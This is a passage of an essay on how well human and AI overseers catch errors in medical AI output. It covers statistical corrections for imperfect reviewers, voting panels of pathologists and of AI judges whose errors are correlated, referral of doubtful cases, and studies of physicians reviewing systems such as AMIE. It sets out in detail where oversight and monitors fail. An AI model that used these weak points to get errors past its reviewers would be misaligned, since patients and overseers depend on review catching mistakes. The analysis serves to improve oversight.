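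*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) had a positive rapid test for HIV. In a separate study, the test had detected 94.1% of infections and correctly given a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, but its standard error, a measure of how far chance could have moved the estimate, was 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty came from the 96.9% figure, which was based on only 32 uninfected people.

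The HIV test was far more accurate than the doctors in the X-ray experiment. The correction divides by *s* − *f*, so the closer the two rates are, the more it magnifies any error in the approval rate. With 400 reviewed cases, the approval rate has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. After the correction, this would be about 4 points for the radiologists and 17 for the internal and emergency physicians, even if *s* and *f* were known exactly. When *s* equals *f*, the correction would require dividing by zero, because overseers approve right and wrong outputs equally often and their approval contains no information about the model.

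Using the wrong rates can be worse than not correcting at all. Suppose a hospital's internal and emergency physicians review a model that is right 90% of the time, and their catch and false-alarm rates match those in the X-ray experiment. They would approve about 74% of its outputs. If the hospital corrected that figure with the radiologists' rates, it would conclude that the model was right 59% of the time. If radiologists did the review and the hospital used the other physicians' rates, the estimate would be 185%. Edwards and colleagues treat impossible estimates as a sign that the assumed rates don't fit the data, but 59% is a possible value, so the hospital couldn't detect that error this way.

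The rates can also change with the model under review. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) used AI judges to grade two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, one judge's *s* − *f* was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Reusing one model's rates for both can make the better model look worse, and a narrow margin of error can make that false result look reliable. A hospital would take the same risk if it measured its physicians' catch rate on last year's model and applied it to this year's.

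Researchers make this kind of assumption when they have no alternative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the Rogan–Gladen correction to estimate how often peer reviewers make similar points, from 65,704 comparisons by an automated judge. The judge's error rates came from a sample with no pairs of human reviewers, so the estimate for such pairs assumes that the same rates hold for them, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

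Measuring *s* and *f* properly requires a set of outputs with known right answers. In one example from Lee and colleagues, where an AI judge had an *s* of 0.7 and an *f* of 0.1, estimating a model's accuracy to within a range of 10 points took about 200 such cases, even with unlimited ungraded outputs. Lee and colleagues treat human judgment as the truth, and assume that people either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. When human reviewers are the imperfect judges, the right answers must come from specialists or later events.

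Once a hospital has those answers, it can count how often the model was right. Dorner and colleagues prove that when a judge is no more accurate than the model, no unbiased correction can cut the number of known answers needed by more than half. With 200 biopsy-confirmed cases and any number of approvals from such physicians, a hospital would therefore learn no more about the model's accuracy than it would from 400 confirmed cases.

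### Changing rates and several right answers

The calculations so far treat the overseer's rates as fixed, but these rates may change as models improve. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on limiting the volume of AI output in high-risk fields, argues that the remaining errors become harder to catch because inspectors miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which keeping supervisors vigilant costs more as AI becomes more accurate.

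A falling catch rate can cancel out a small gain in accuracy, but not a large one. An overseer with a catch rate of 0.4 would let through 60 errors in 1,000 outputs from a model that is 90% accurate. If the overseer caught no errors, 70 would get through from a model that is 93% accurate, but only ten from one that is 99% accurate. The volume of work may also grow. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency makes half as many mistakes per application as before, but developers who use AI send it three times as many applications, so it approves 50% more harmful ones.

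Overseers may also learn to trust a better model, as doctors did in Groh and colleagues' skin-photograph experiment, and so raise fewer false alarms. If the false-alarm rate were 0.02 instead of 0.1, a model with 90% accuracy would still be about 90% accurate after review, rather than 83%. The estimated losses are therefore probably too large when overseers get regular feedback about the model's accuracy.

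Experiments may also overstate catch rates if they plant mistakes at random, as Gaube and colleagues did, because some of the mistakes then fall on easy cases. A real model presumably makes more of its mistakes on hard cases, where the overseer is also more likely to go wrong.

The formula for accuracy after review also assumes that each case has only one right answer, so an overseer who rejects a right answer must end up with a wrong one. This is reasonable for a biopsy but less so for a treatment plan, because two different plans may both be good. If half of the answers that replaced right ones were also right, the hypothetical overseer would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to 87.5% instead of 83%, and the break-even point would rise from 67% to 80%.

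### When some errors cost more than others

Average accuracy counts a missed melanoma and an unnecessary biopsy as one error each. Let *H* be the average harm that the overseer prevents by repairing a wrong output, and *c* the average harm from spoiling a right one. Review is then worthwhile, apart from the overseer's time, if

(1 − *a*)*srH* > *afc*

For the 90% model and the invented overseer, review benefits patients only if *H* is more than 4.5 times *c*. A missed melanoma could easily be that much worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so review may benefit patients even though it lowers accuracy from 90% to 83%. For a 99% model, *H* must be more than 49.5 times *c*.

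However, the overseer has to catch the most harmful errors, and an average catch rate may hide a low rate for those. At the rates in the pooled melanoma studies, primary care physicians who relied on their own examination would catch about nine in ten of the harmless lesions that a model had classified as melanoma, but only about half of the melanomas that it had classified as harmless, which are the more dangerous errors.

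An overseer who can only flag a diagnosis, not replace it, does less damage. Out of 100 diagnoses from the 90% accurate model, the hypothetical overseer would flag 13, of which four are wrong and nine right. If a specialist then diagnosed all 13 correctly, accuracy would rise to 94%. To improve on the model, the specialist must get more than nine of the 13 (69%) right. Catching four errors would take 13 specialist consultations.

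Flagging makes most sense as a guard against rare catastrophes. Suppose a model writes 10,000 prescriptions, five of which would kill the patient. A pharmacist with a catch rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 would stop two of the five and hold up about 1,000 safe ones. If a false alarm leads only to a phone call and a short delay, saving a life is worth 500 of them. The model's measured accuracy would barely change, because two prescriptions are 0.02% of the total.

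The 0.4 would be hard to verify, since five real cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate. The hospital would have to add fake lethal prescriptions to the pharmacist's queue and count how many got through. It would also have to keep them rare, because a pharmacist who saw one every hour would probably be more alert than one who saw one a year.

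## Adding reviewers and referring hard cases

If a clinic's physicians miss too many of a model's mistakes, the clinic could have several physicians vote on each diagnosis, or have them refer doubtful cases to a specialist. The third premise of the argument from medicine is that neither measure closes the gap.

### What a vote can do

Suppose three readers answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is wrong with probability *e*. The majority is wrong if all three err, which has probability *e*³, or if exactly two do, which has probability 3*e*²(1 − *e*). The sum is

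3*e*² − 2*e*³

If three readers are each wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong 24.7% of the time, the majority is wrong 15.3% of the time. The benefit shrinks as *e* approaches 50%, and beyond that point voting raises the error rate. If each reader is wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong 65% of the time.

The practising pathologists in the breast-biopsy study had an error rate of 24.7%. Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues (2016) used the pathologists' 6,900 readings to simulate the effect of second opinions in *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions*. They formed every possible trio of pathologists who had read the same slide without knowing each other's answers. If the first two agreed, their diagnosis stood. If they disagreed, the third reading decided, and if all three differed, the middle category became the final diagnosis.

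With second opinions on every case, the misclassification rate fell from 24.7% to 18.1%. The formula only roughly estimates this overall rate, because the pathologists chose among four categories and two pathologists could be wrong in different ways. But it does apply to each direction of error separately, because the final diagnosis is always the middle of the three readings and is too mild or too severe only when at least two readings err in that direction.

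In the simulation, voting reduced the share of diagnoses that were too mild from 14.8% to 12.1%, and the share that were too severe from 9.9% to 6.0%. If the pathologists' errors had been independent, the shares would have fallen to 5.9% and 2.7%, a total reduction of 16 percentage points instead of 6.6.

Many pathologists evidently misread the same slides. For atypia, the misclassification rate was 52.2% for single readers and stayed above 34% under all 12 strategies. The choice of readers also mattered. Pathologists who saw at least ten breast biopsies a week misclassified 21.5% of cases alone and 14.3% when others with similar caseloads gave the second and third opinions, the lowest overall rate of any strategy.

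### Second opinions on moles and melanomas

Voting improved accuracy less for mole biopsies. When Piepkorn and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation, second opinions on every case lowered the misclassification rate only from 47.9% to 44.8%. The share of diagnoses that were too severe halved, from 6.3% to 3.1%, but the share that were too mild barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.7%. Pathologists whose diagnosis was too severe were usually in a minority and were outvoted, but when a diagnosis was too mild, other readers had often made the same mistake.

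The next table gives the percentage of diagnoses that were too mild in each class. The middle column gives the formula's result, assuming that every slide in a class is equally hard.

| Reference diagnosis | One reader | Three independent readers | Three readers in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderately dysplastic mole | 62.8 | 68.8 | 65.8 |
| Severely dysplastic mole or melanoma in situ | 54.1 | 56.1 | 54.9 |
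| Thin invasive melanoma | 48.1 | 47.2 | 47.7 |
| Thicker invasive melanoma | 27.9 | 19.0 | 26.0 |

Most pathologists rated moderately dysplastic moles as less serious than they were, so a vote made that error more common. The clearest sign of shared error is in the thicker melanomas, where most single readings were right and a vote should have helped. If each pathologist had a 28% chance of misreading any one of these melanomas, voting would have cut the error rate to 19%. If every pathologist misread the same 28% and read the rest correctly, voting would have changed nothing. The actual error rate with voting was 26%, which is much closer to the second possibility, and its margin of error (21.6% to 31.2%) excludes 19%.

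Piepkorn and colleagues also varied who gave the opinions, which tests the third premise directly.

| Readers | All misclassified (%) | Too mild (%) | Thin melanomas misclassified (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One general pathologist | 52.8 | 46.7 | 66.2 |
| General pathologists throughout | 50.1 | 47.1 | 61.6 |
| Two general pathologists, dermatopathologist settles disputes | 46.0 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
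| General pathologist first, then dermatopathologists | 40.7 | 37.4 | 45.8 |
| One dermatopathologist | 40.5 | 34.0 | 43.5 |
| Dermatopathologists throughout | 36.7 | 33.0 | 38.5 |

Three general pathologists were almost ten points worse than one dermatopathologist. Having a dermatopathologist settle disputes closed about half of the gap. The rest remained because the specialist never saw the slides on which two general pathologists agreed on a wrong diagnosis. When dermatopathologists gave both the second and third opinions, the result was about as good as one dermatopathologist working alone. The best arrangement, which used only dermatopathologists, still misclassified more than a third of the slides.

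Voting would help more in ordinary practice than these totals suggest, because the test set had few harmless moles. Three general pathologists voting together misclassified 2.0% of benign lesions, compared with 6.5% for one alone. With the Pacific Northwest health plan's mix of cases, voting would cut false alarms on benign lesions from about 54 to 17 per 1,000 biopsies. But it would do little for patients whose melanomas looked harmless.

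### Groups that beat a specialist

Other research goes against the third premise. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosing. Each user had independently submitted a ranked list of diagnoses. The researchers gave a first choice one point, a second choice half a point and a third choice a third of a point, then added up each diagnosis's points across a group. If one doctor lists appendicitis and then gastroenteritis, and another lists gastroenteritis and then a kidney stone, gastroenteritis comes first with 1.5 points.

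A list counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among its top three. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine 85.6%. In 166 cases, the researchers could compare individual specialists in the relevant field with groups of non-specialists. The specialists were right 66.3% of the time, pairs of non-specialists 77.7%, and groups of nine non-specialists 85.5%.

Single non-specialists were right 63.9% of the time on those cases, though, so there was hardly any accuracy gap to close. Most users were trainees, and only 54 specialists took part in the comparison. Counting the top three diagnoses also inflates a group's accuracy, because each member can contribute a different possibility. But groups of nine were still 19.7 points more accurate than individuals when each user contributed one diagnosis and only the group's leading choice counted.

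An experiment with skin photographs by Groh and colleagues had a similar result with a much larger gap. The most common leading diagnosis among the primary care physicians was right 33% of the time, compared with 14% for a single primary care physician and 27% for a single dermatologist. Pooled generalists did better than one specialist, though not as well as pooled dermatologists (48%). For 42% of the images, no primary care physician listed the right disease, so no method of voting could have produced it.

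Pooling probably works better in these studies because the doctors could name any disease. Their wrong answers are spread over many diagnoses, so the right one can get the most votes even when most doctors miss it. Pathologists grading a mole have only a few classes to choose from, so those who are wrong often choose the same class. The third premise holds for the mole biopsies but fails for some open-ended diagnoses.

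When three physicians vote to approve or reject a model's diagnosis, any two who are wrong must have voted the same way. If each physician wrote down their own diagnosis instead, their wrong answers could differ, though the work would take longer.

Grouping can also reduce accuracy on hard cases while improving it on average. In *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting* (Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues, 2024), simulated groups of British general practitioners chose their members' most common diagnosis. With written cases, where individuals were right 63% of the time without computer support, grouping improved accuracy in eight of nine cases. With actors playing the patients, individuals were right 48% of the time, and grouping reduced accuracy in five of 12 cases. Grouping generally did worse as cases got harder, because the most common diagnosis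 was more often wrong.

### Panels of AI judges

AI developers often use AI models to judge other models' outputs, and some combine several judges by vote. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 1,000 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The reference standard for each item was the most common answer among 100 people.

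Kohli measured how strongly the judges' errors went together. The average correlation between two judges, *φ*, was 0.39, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 would mean that they always failed on the same items. A panel of *k* judges is then worth roughly

*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

independent votes, which comes to 2.2 for the nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6.

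The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of the items, and its best member on 71.8%. Judges with the same error rates but independent mistakes would have reached about 94% as a panel. On two other sets of items, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. More sophisticated vote weighting closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges this accurate would almost certainly be right if they all agreed.

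A panel can still be the better choice when nobody knows in advance which judge is best. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, reports that a panel of 21 judges, each a combination of a model and a prompt, was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes but still outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated more strongly within a family of models (0.53) than between families (0.34), so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

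Asking one model repeatedly adds even less. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) sampled several votes from the same model and found that the errors correlated at 0.94 to 0.97 for one model family and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. Mixing families didn't make the errors independent either.

Doctors may not be much more independent than these models. Yang and colleagues use a standard statistical model to predict a panel's accuracy from the correlation between its members' errors. Fitting the same model to the breast pathologists' readings gives a correlation of about 0.36 for diagnoses that were too mild and 0.2 for those that were too severe. The estimates are rough because the statistical model assumes a particular spread of easy and hard cases. In Kohli's data, people were more independent than AI judges, with the equivalent of 4.0 to 5.8 independent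 votes. But they were labelling everyday sentences and hadn't all learned the same diagnostic criteria.

So a developer has to test a panel's judges together on cases with known answers and count how often they fail on the same ones, because the number of judges isn't enough to work out the panel's reliability. The mole-biopsy results also suggest that adding a better judge helps more than adding several of the same kind, especially if the better judge sees some of the cases on which the others agree.

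### Whether doctors know which cases to refer

Specialists can't read everything, so someone has to choose which cases they see. The pathologists in the biopsy studies chose these cases fairly well. After reading each mole slide, they said whether they would want a second opinion, and they wanted one for 43.4% of their readings. Giving second opinions only in those cases lowered the misclassification rate to 45.5%, compared with 44.8% when every case got one. This gave about three-quarters of the benefit, whereas choosing the same number of cases at random would have given 43%.

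The breast pathologists wanted a second opinion on 35% of their readings, most often when they had diagnosed atypia. Among the selective strategies, getting a second opinion whenever the pathologist wanted one or laboratory policy required one came closest to reviewing every case, with a misclassification rate of 19.2% compared with 18.1%.

If laboratory policies alone determine which cases get a second review, the reviews can go to cases where errors are rare. About two-thirds of American pathology laboratories require some second reviews, and most of those laboratories require them for new diagnoses of invasive breast cancer. Pathologists rarely get these diagnoses wrong, and limiting second opinions to them lowered the misclassification rate only to 23.9%, a change that could easily be due to chance. Elmore and colleagues point out that such reviews may still be worthwhile, given what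 the treatment involves.

For moles, reviewing only the most serious diagnoses made some results worse. One strategy called for a second opinion only when the first pathologist diagnosed a thicker invasive melanoma. Among patients who had one, the misclassification rate rose from 27.9% to 33.6%, because other readers reviewed the first pathologist's correct diagnoses and sometimes outvoted them, but never reviewed the melanomas that the first pathologist had undercalled. The strategy reduced overcalls of thin melanomas, but its overall misclassification rate was no better than a single reader's.

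A clinic could easily make the same mistake with an AI model. If physicians review only the lesions that the model calls cancer, they can correct false alarms but can't find the cancers it missed. They may also reject some correct diagnoses.

Primary care physicians seem to be worse than pathologists at choosing what to refer. In the skin-photograph experiment, all of their suggested diagnoses were wrong for 81% of the images, but they said they would refer the patient to a dermatologist for only 28%. They therefore misdiagnosed at least 53% of the images without choosing to refer the patient. They would have ordered a biopsy for another 7% at most. With a real patient, they might have referred more often or asked the patient to come back. A dermatologist looking at the same photograph would also have been wrong more often than right.

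These physicians' confidence was also a poor guide to whether they were right. Most left the confidence slider at its default of 50%. Among those who moved it, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of only 0.14 to 0.17 for both primary care physicians and dermatologists.

A 2013 study by Meyer and colleagues, discussed on the Harvard patient-safety podcast *Bold and Wrong*, tested confidence more directly. They gave 118 general internists two easier written cases and two harder ones. The internists diagnosed 55.3% of the easier cases correctly and 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.4 out of 10. They asked for more reference materials on the harder cases, but generally not for more tests or consultations. More confident doctors requested fewer tests. The study used only four cases, two of them so hard that almost everyone failed, so it can't show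 how well doctors' confidence matches their accuracy across a normal day's patients.

Two smaller studies suggest the same. Doctors in *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* had a median confidence of 8 out of 10 both in the 60 cases they solved and in the 51 they didn't. In *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, internal medicine residents wanted to consult another resource in 68% of the cases they got wrong and 59% of those they got right, a difference that chance could explain. They found the cases they got wrong more complex and put more effort into them, so they had some sense of which cases were difficult, but this didn't clearly affect whether they wanted to consult another resource.

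Blanchard and colleagues simulated groups of doctors and gave each group the diagnosis of its most confident member. This improved accuracy slightly on written cases but not at all with patients played by actors, where confidence had no relation to accuracy. Using the most experienced member's diagnosis instead generally reduced accuracy.

The pathologists may have done better partly because they asked for help so often. In French laboratories, where asking for help meant sending real slides to an expert, pathologists did not flag 17 fully discordant sarcoma cases. Pathologists also have the whole slide in front of them and can see when its features fall between two diagnoses, whereas a physician who has never heard of a rare lymphoma may see nothing unusual in what looks like eczema.

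### Sending AI outputs to an expert

The residents' figures show how much specialist time poorly aimed escalation can waste. Suppose a model is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, and the physicians reviewing its diagnoses escalate 68% of the wrong ones and 59% of the right ones. A specialist would receive 599 cases, 68 of them with errors. Sending 599 cases at random would catch about 60 errors. The residents were judging their own diagnoses, so their rates may not carry over to a model's, but a clinic should measure both rates before relying on physicians' doubts to decide which cases to escalate.

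A clinic could also refer cases when reviewers disagree, but then, as when a dermatopathologist settles disputes, the expert sees only cases on which someone has already objected. In Kohli's main test, all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. Referring only disagreements would have missed most of these, because the judges usually made the same mistake. A clinic can find such errors only if it also sends specialists a random sample of the outputs that everyone approved. If 2% of approved diagnoses were wrong, a specialist would have to read about 50 of them, on average, to find one.

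## What happens when generalist doctors oversee medical AI

In the X-ray and mammogram experiments, doctors reviewed prepared advice about single images. A doctor overseeing a diagnostic AI system might instead have to review a whole consultation, including the patient's history, a list of possible diagnoses, a treatment plan and a message to the patient. Researchers at Google have tested this arrangement with primary care physicians as overseers.

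### Primary care physicians reviewing AMIE's drafts

Vedadi and colleagues built a version of AMIE that interviews patients by text chat but leaves all individual medical advice to an overseeing doctor. After each chat, it drafts a clinical note and a message to the patient. The doctor reads the drafts alongside the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

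Trained actors played the patients in 60 invented cases. Each actor presented the same case separately to AMIE, to a primary care physician early in their career, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rule against giving advice as AMIE and wrote the same kinds of drafts. The overseers were 20 other primary care physicians with a median of 12 years' experience, who did not know whether a person or an AI system had written each draft. A separate group of 19 primary care physicians, who were given the intended diagnosis, then rated both the original and the edited drafts.

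| | AMIE | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 80.0% | 93.3% |
| Edits improved the diagnoses | 6.7% | 20.0% | 16.7% |
| Raters judged the overall result favourably | 68.3% | 35.0% | 43.3% |

The overseers accepted as many messages from the nurse practitioners and physician assistants as from AMIE, although AMIE's leading diagnosis was right much more often. A clinic that judged the three sources by acceptance rates would have missed that difference.

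The overseers' edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in 4 of the 60 cases and made them worse in 13, but tended to improve the human drafts. Their break-even point therefore seems to lie between the quality of the human drafts and that of AMIE's.

The study doesn't allow a more exact estimate. An automated rater measured how often the leading diagnosis was correct, while the physicians rated how appropriate the whole list of diagnoses was. A list can therefore become slightly less appropriate while its leading diagnosis stays correct. Vedadi and colleagues also suggest that regression to the mean could explain part of the pattern, because drafts with very high ratings have more room to fall than to rise.

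The overseers were better at some parts of the job than others. About 12.5% of AMIE's notes contained something the patient hadn't said, a rate similar to the clinicians' own, and the overseers consistently corrected these errors. They could check a note against the transcript, but had nothing similar for checking a diagnosis. Their edits also improved AMIE's recommendations for follow-up, but generally made its choice of tests worse.

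Many edits had little to do with medical errors. AMIE's notes were long, and the overseers often shortened them, for instance by deleting the reasons for the diagnoses. In interviews, they described editing as mentally demanding, partly because they were writing for the patient, other doctors and billing at once. Overseeing AMIE still took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

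The arrangement was new to the clinicians and overseers, but not to AMIE. The clinicians had to take a history without giving advice, which physicians rarely do, so their scores probably understate their ability. The overseers had no specific training and could not contact the patient. The raters were also generalists, so they may have made some of the same mistakes as the overseers, although knowing the intended diagnosis would have helped them. The overseers never diagnosed the cases alone, so nobody knows how far their accuracy fell short of AMIE's.

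### Planted errors in a chatbot's advice

Other researchers have inserted mistakes into AI advice on purpose, which shows how doctors respond to mistakes more directly than AMIE's unplanned ones do. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in 2025. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o) as well as their usual references. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained serious errors.

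Physicians given error-free recommendations ranked the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 18.3 percentage points. These averages cover all six cases, but only three had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the other three, physicians given the flawed set were right in roughly 54% to 62% of the cases with errors.

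These physicians did better than most doctors given wrong advice in the image experiments, perhaps because they could ignore the chatbot. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted it, so some may never have read the errors. The trial also had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the 18-point gap may come from the second group missing good advice rather than being misled by bad advice.

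Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light and a numerical rating of the recommendation. The rating was the average of scores from three language models of different families. The physicians who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9.

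The warnings may work less well on a chatbot's own mistakes. The researchers had planted the errors, so the other models were not especially likely to make them too. When a model makes a mistake of its own, models from other families often get the same case wrong, as they did on the panels of AI judges, so a shared error could get a green light.

Training in the field itself seems to help doctors resist misleading AI estimates. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes an experiment in which radiology residents judged written breast-imaging cases alongside a language model's estimates of cancer risk. Residents with more training showed less automation bias, with an odds ratio of 0.09. If half of the less experienced residents followed a misleading estimate, that ratio would mean about 8% of the more experienced ones did. The study had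 only about 20 residents, so the true effect could be much smaller.

### Real mistakes with convincing citations

Some AI systems cite sources so that doctors can check their answers. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested such a system, CORA, with 46 physicians in dermatology. All were specialists or specialists in training, so they probably did better than generalists would. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and gave a final answer. CORA's errors were mistakes the system actually made, not ones added for the study.

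The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Chanda and colleagues give enough detail to divide up the 736 answers:

| | CORA right (644) | CORA wrong (92) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |
| Physician right in the end | 577 | 31 |

CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so the physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had accepted all its answers. Their final answers were right on 31 of the 92 questions that CORA got wrong, so the product *sr* was about 0.34. Their final answers were wrong on 67 of the 644 questions that CORA got right, a false-alarm rate of about 0.10. The break-even accuracy for these rates is 76%, close to the figure for the radiologists in the X-ray experiment.

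All 31 came from the 48 cases in which the physician had already been right. When the physician and CORA were both wrong at first, the physician never reached the right answer. Seeing a wrong answer with its sources evidently didn't prompt these physicians to work out a better one.

In the 48 cases, physicians were much more likely to keep their own right answer when they thought that no citation supported CORA's wrong one. They kept it in 23 of 25 such cases (92%), but in only 8 of 23 (35%) when they thought that at least one citation did. Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign the citations, so questions with persuasive sources may have been harder in other ways. Citations were still useful evidence, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and on 65.8% of the others. Trusting a well-supported answer is therefore a sensible rule,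 but it fails on some of the most misleading errors.

### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

The image experiments left open whether doctors should answer before they see an AI's advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American clinicians, nearly all in internal medicine. They had an hour for up to six written cases. One group saw a customised GPT-4 system's analysis before giving their own, and the other saw it after. In both groups, the system then compared the clinician's analysis with its own, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis.

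| | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Clinicians with conventional resources only | 75% |
| Clinicians who answered before the AI | 82% |
| Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, since the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about ten points. On final diagnoses and next steps, the decisions that matter most to a patient, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Answering first may still be a good safeguard. The AI was usually right, so anchoring on it usually helped, and the trial had no planted errors to test how clinicians do when it is wrong.

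Among clinicians who answered first, the AI's analysis raised the score for those decisions in 52 cases and lowered it in 12 (8%), so these clinicians benefited from the AI overall. The AI alone scored higher than both groups, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The order also affected the AI's answers. Everett and colleagues had instructed the system to analyse each case independently, but it had access to the answers of clinicians who went first. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% when the AI had. A clinic that wants independent readings from the doctor and the model would have to hide each one's answer from the other.

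In Chanda's and Everett's studies, doctors with AI did 7 to 12 points better than doctors alone but somewhat worse than AI alone. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI tool for its doctors needs the comparison with doctors alone, while one deciding whether to keep having doctors check the AI needs the comparison with AI alone.

### AMIE and other systems with real patients

In written cases, doctors can't examine the patient or wait to see how the illness develops. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE in a primary care practice in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with AMIE before urgent but non-emergency appointments. Their clinician then received the transcript, a summary and AMIE's list of possible diagnoses. Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in October that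 The Lancet had published the study.

An internal medicine physician watched every chat live and was told to stop it if, for example, the patient became very distressed or the conversation might lead to harm. No physician stopped a chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement. Clinicians who read the transcript before a visit found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases.

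The absence of safety stops is encouraging about AMIE, but it is little evidence of how well the supervisors catch errors. The study had no known dangerous errors, so we can't calculate what share of them supervisors would catch. The criteria for stopping a chat also concerned immediate safety, so a supervisor could follow them and still let through a wrong diagnosis that looked harmless. Routine live supervision would be expensive anyway, because a physician has to supervise the whole chat.

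AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 90% of cases, according to a review of the patients' records eight weeks later. This figure may slightly overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the clinicians who wrote those records could see its list before making their own diagnosis. Blinded raters found AMIE's diagnoses and the clinicians' diagnoses similar in quality, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. The clinicians had the information AMIE had gathered and could also examine the patient, so the comparison doesn't show which would have done better alone.

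Oversight looked more effective in a randomised trial of AMIE in cardiology. The overseers were general cardiologists, who count as generalists when a case belongs to a subspecialty of heart disease. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports that the cardiologists found clinically significant inventions in 6.5% of AMIE's responses, such as a feature that the heart scan report did not explicitly mention. Oversight identified most of them, and AMIE and a cardiologist together made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it leaves out any inventions they missed. The example, like the inventions in AMIE's notes, is also of a kind that a reader can check, in this case against the scan report.

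*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports another trial, which checked for signs that doctors simply copy a chatbot. A system called PreA prepared some patients' cases before they saw a specialist. The researchers then tried to tell from the doctors' notes which patients had used PreA, and did hardly better than chance. Diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly either. Wholesale copying would probably have made the notes differ noticeably. But if PreA's assessments mostly matched what the doctors would have written anyway, the notes would look alike however much the doctors relied on it.

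### How far physicians agree when they grade AI

In nearly all of these studies, physicians decide what counts as a good answer. They can be very consistent when they have a detailed rubric. The two physicians who scored Everett's cases used an expert rubric, and their scores had a reliability of 0.91, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Agreement is lower when graders have to interpret what they read. Vedadi and colleagues asked three medical students to label 1,309 passages of conversation to train AMIE's safeguard against giving individual medical advice. The students had a written definition of such advice and agreed 80% of the time. The overseers and raters in the main study also disagreed about what made a good edit. The overseers thought about 40% of the sections they read needed editing for a clinically significant reason, but in 43.3% of cases the raters thought the overseer had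 not edited the patient's message appropriately.

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) is a much larger attempt to grade health advice, with 5,000 conversations and criteria written by 262 physicians. OpenAI found that its automated grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. When OpenAI asked physicians to improve its models' answers, they succeeded with models from September 2024 but not with the stronger models from April 2025. Likewise, in the AMIE study, review helped the weaker drafts but not the stronger ones. HealthBench also has the same weakness as that study, because physicians wrote the criteria and an edit can be valuable in ways the criteria don't measure.

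### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

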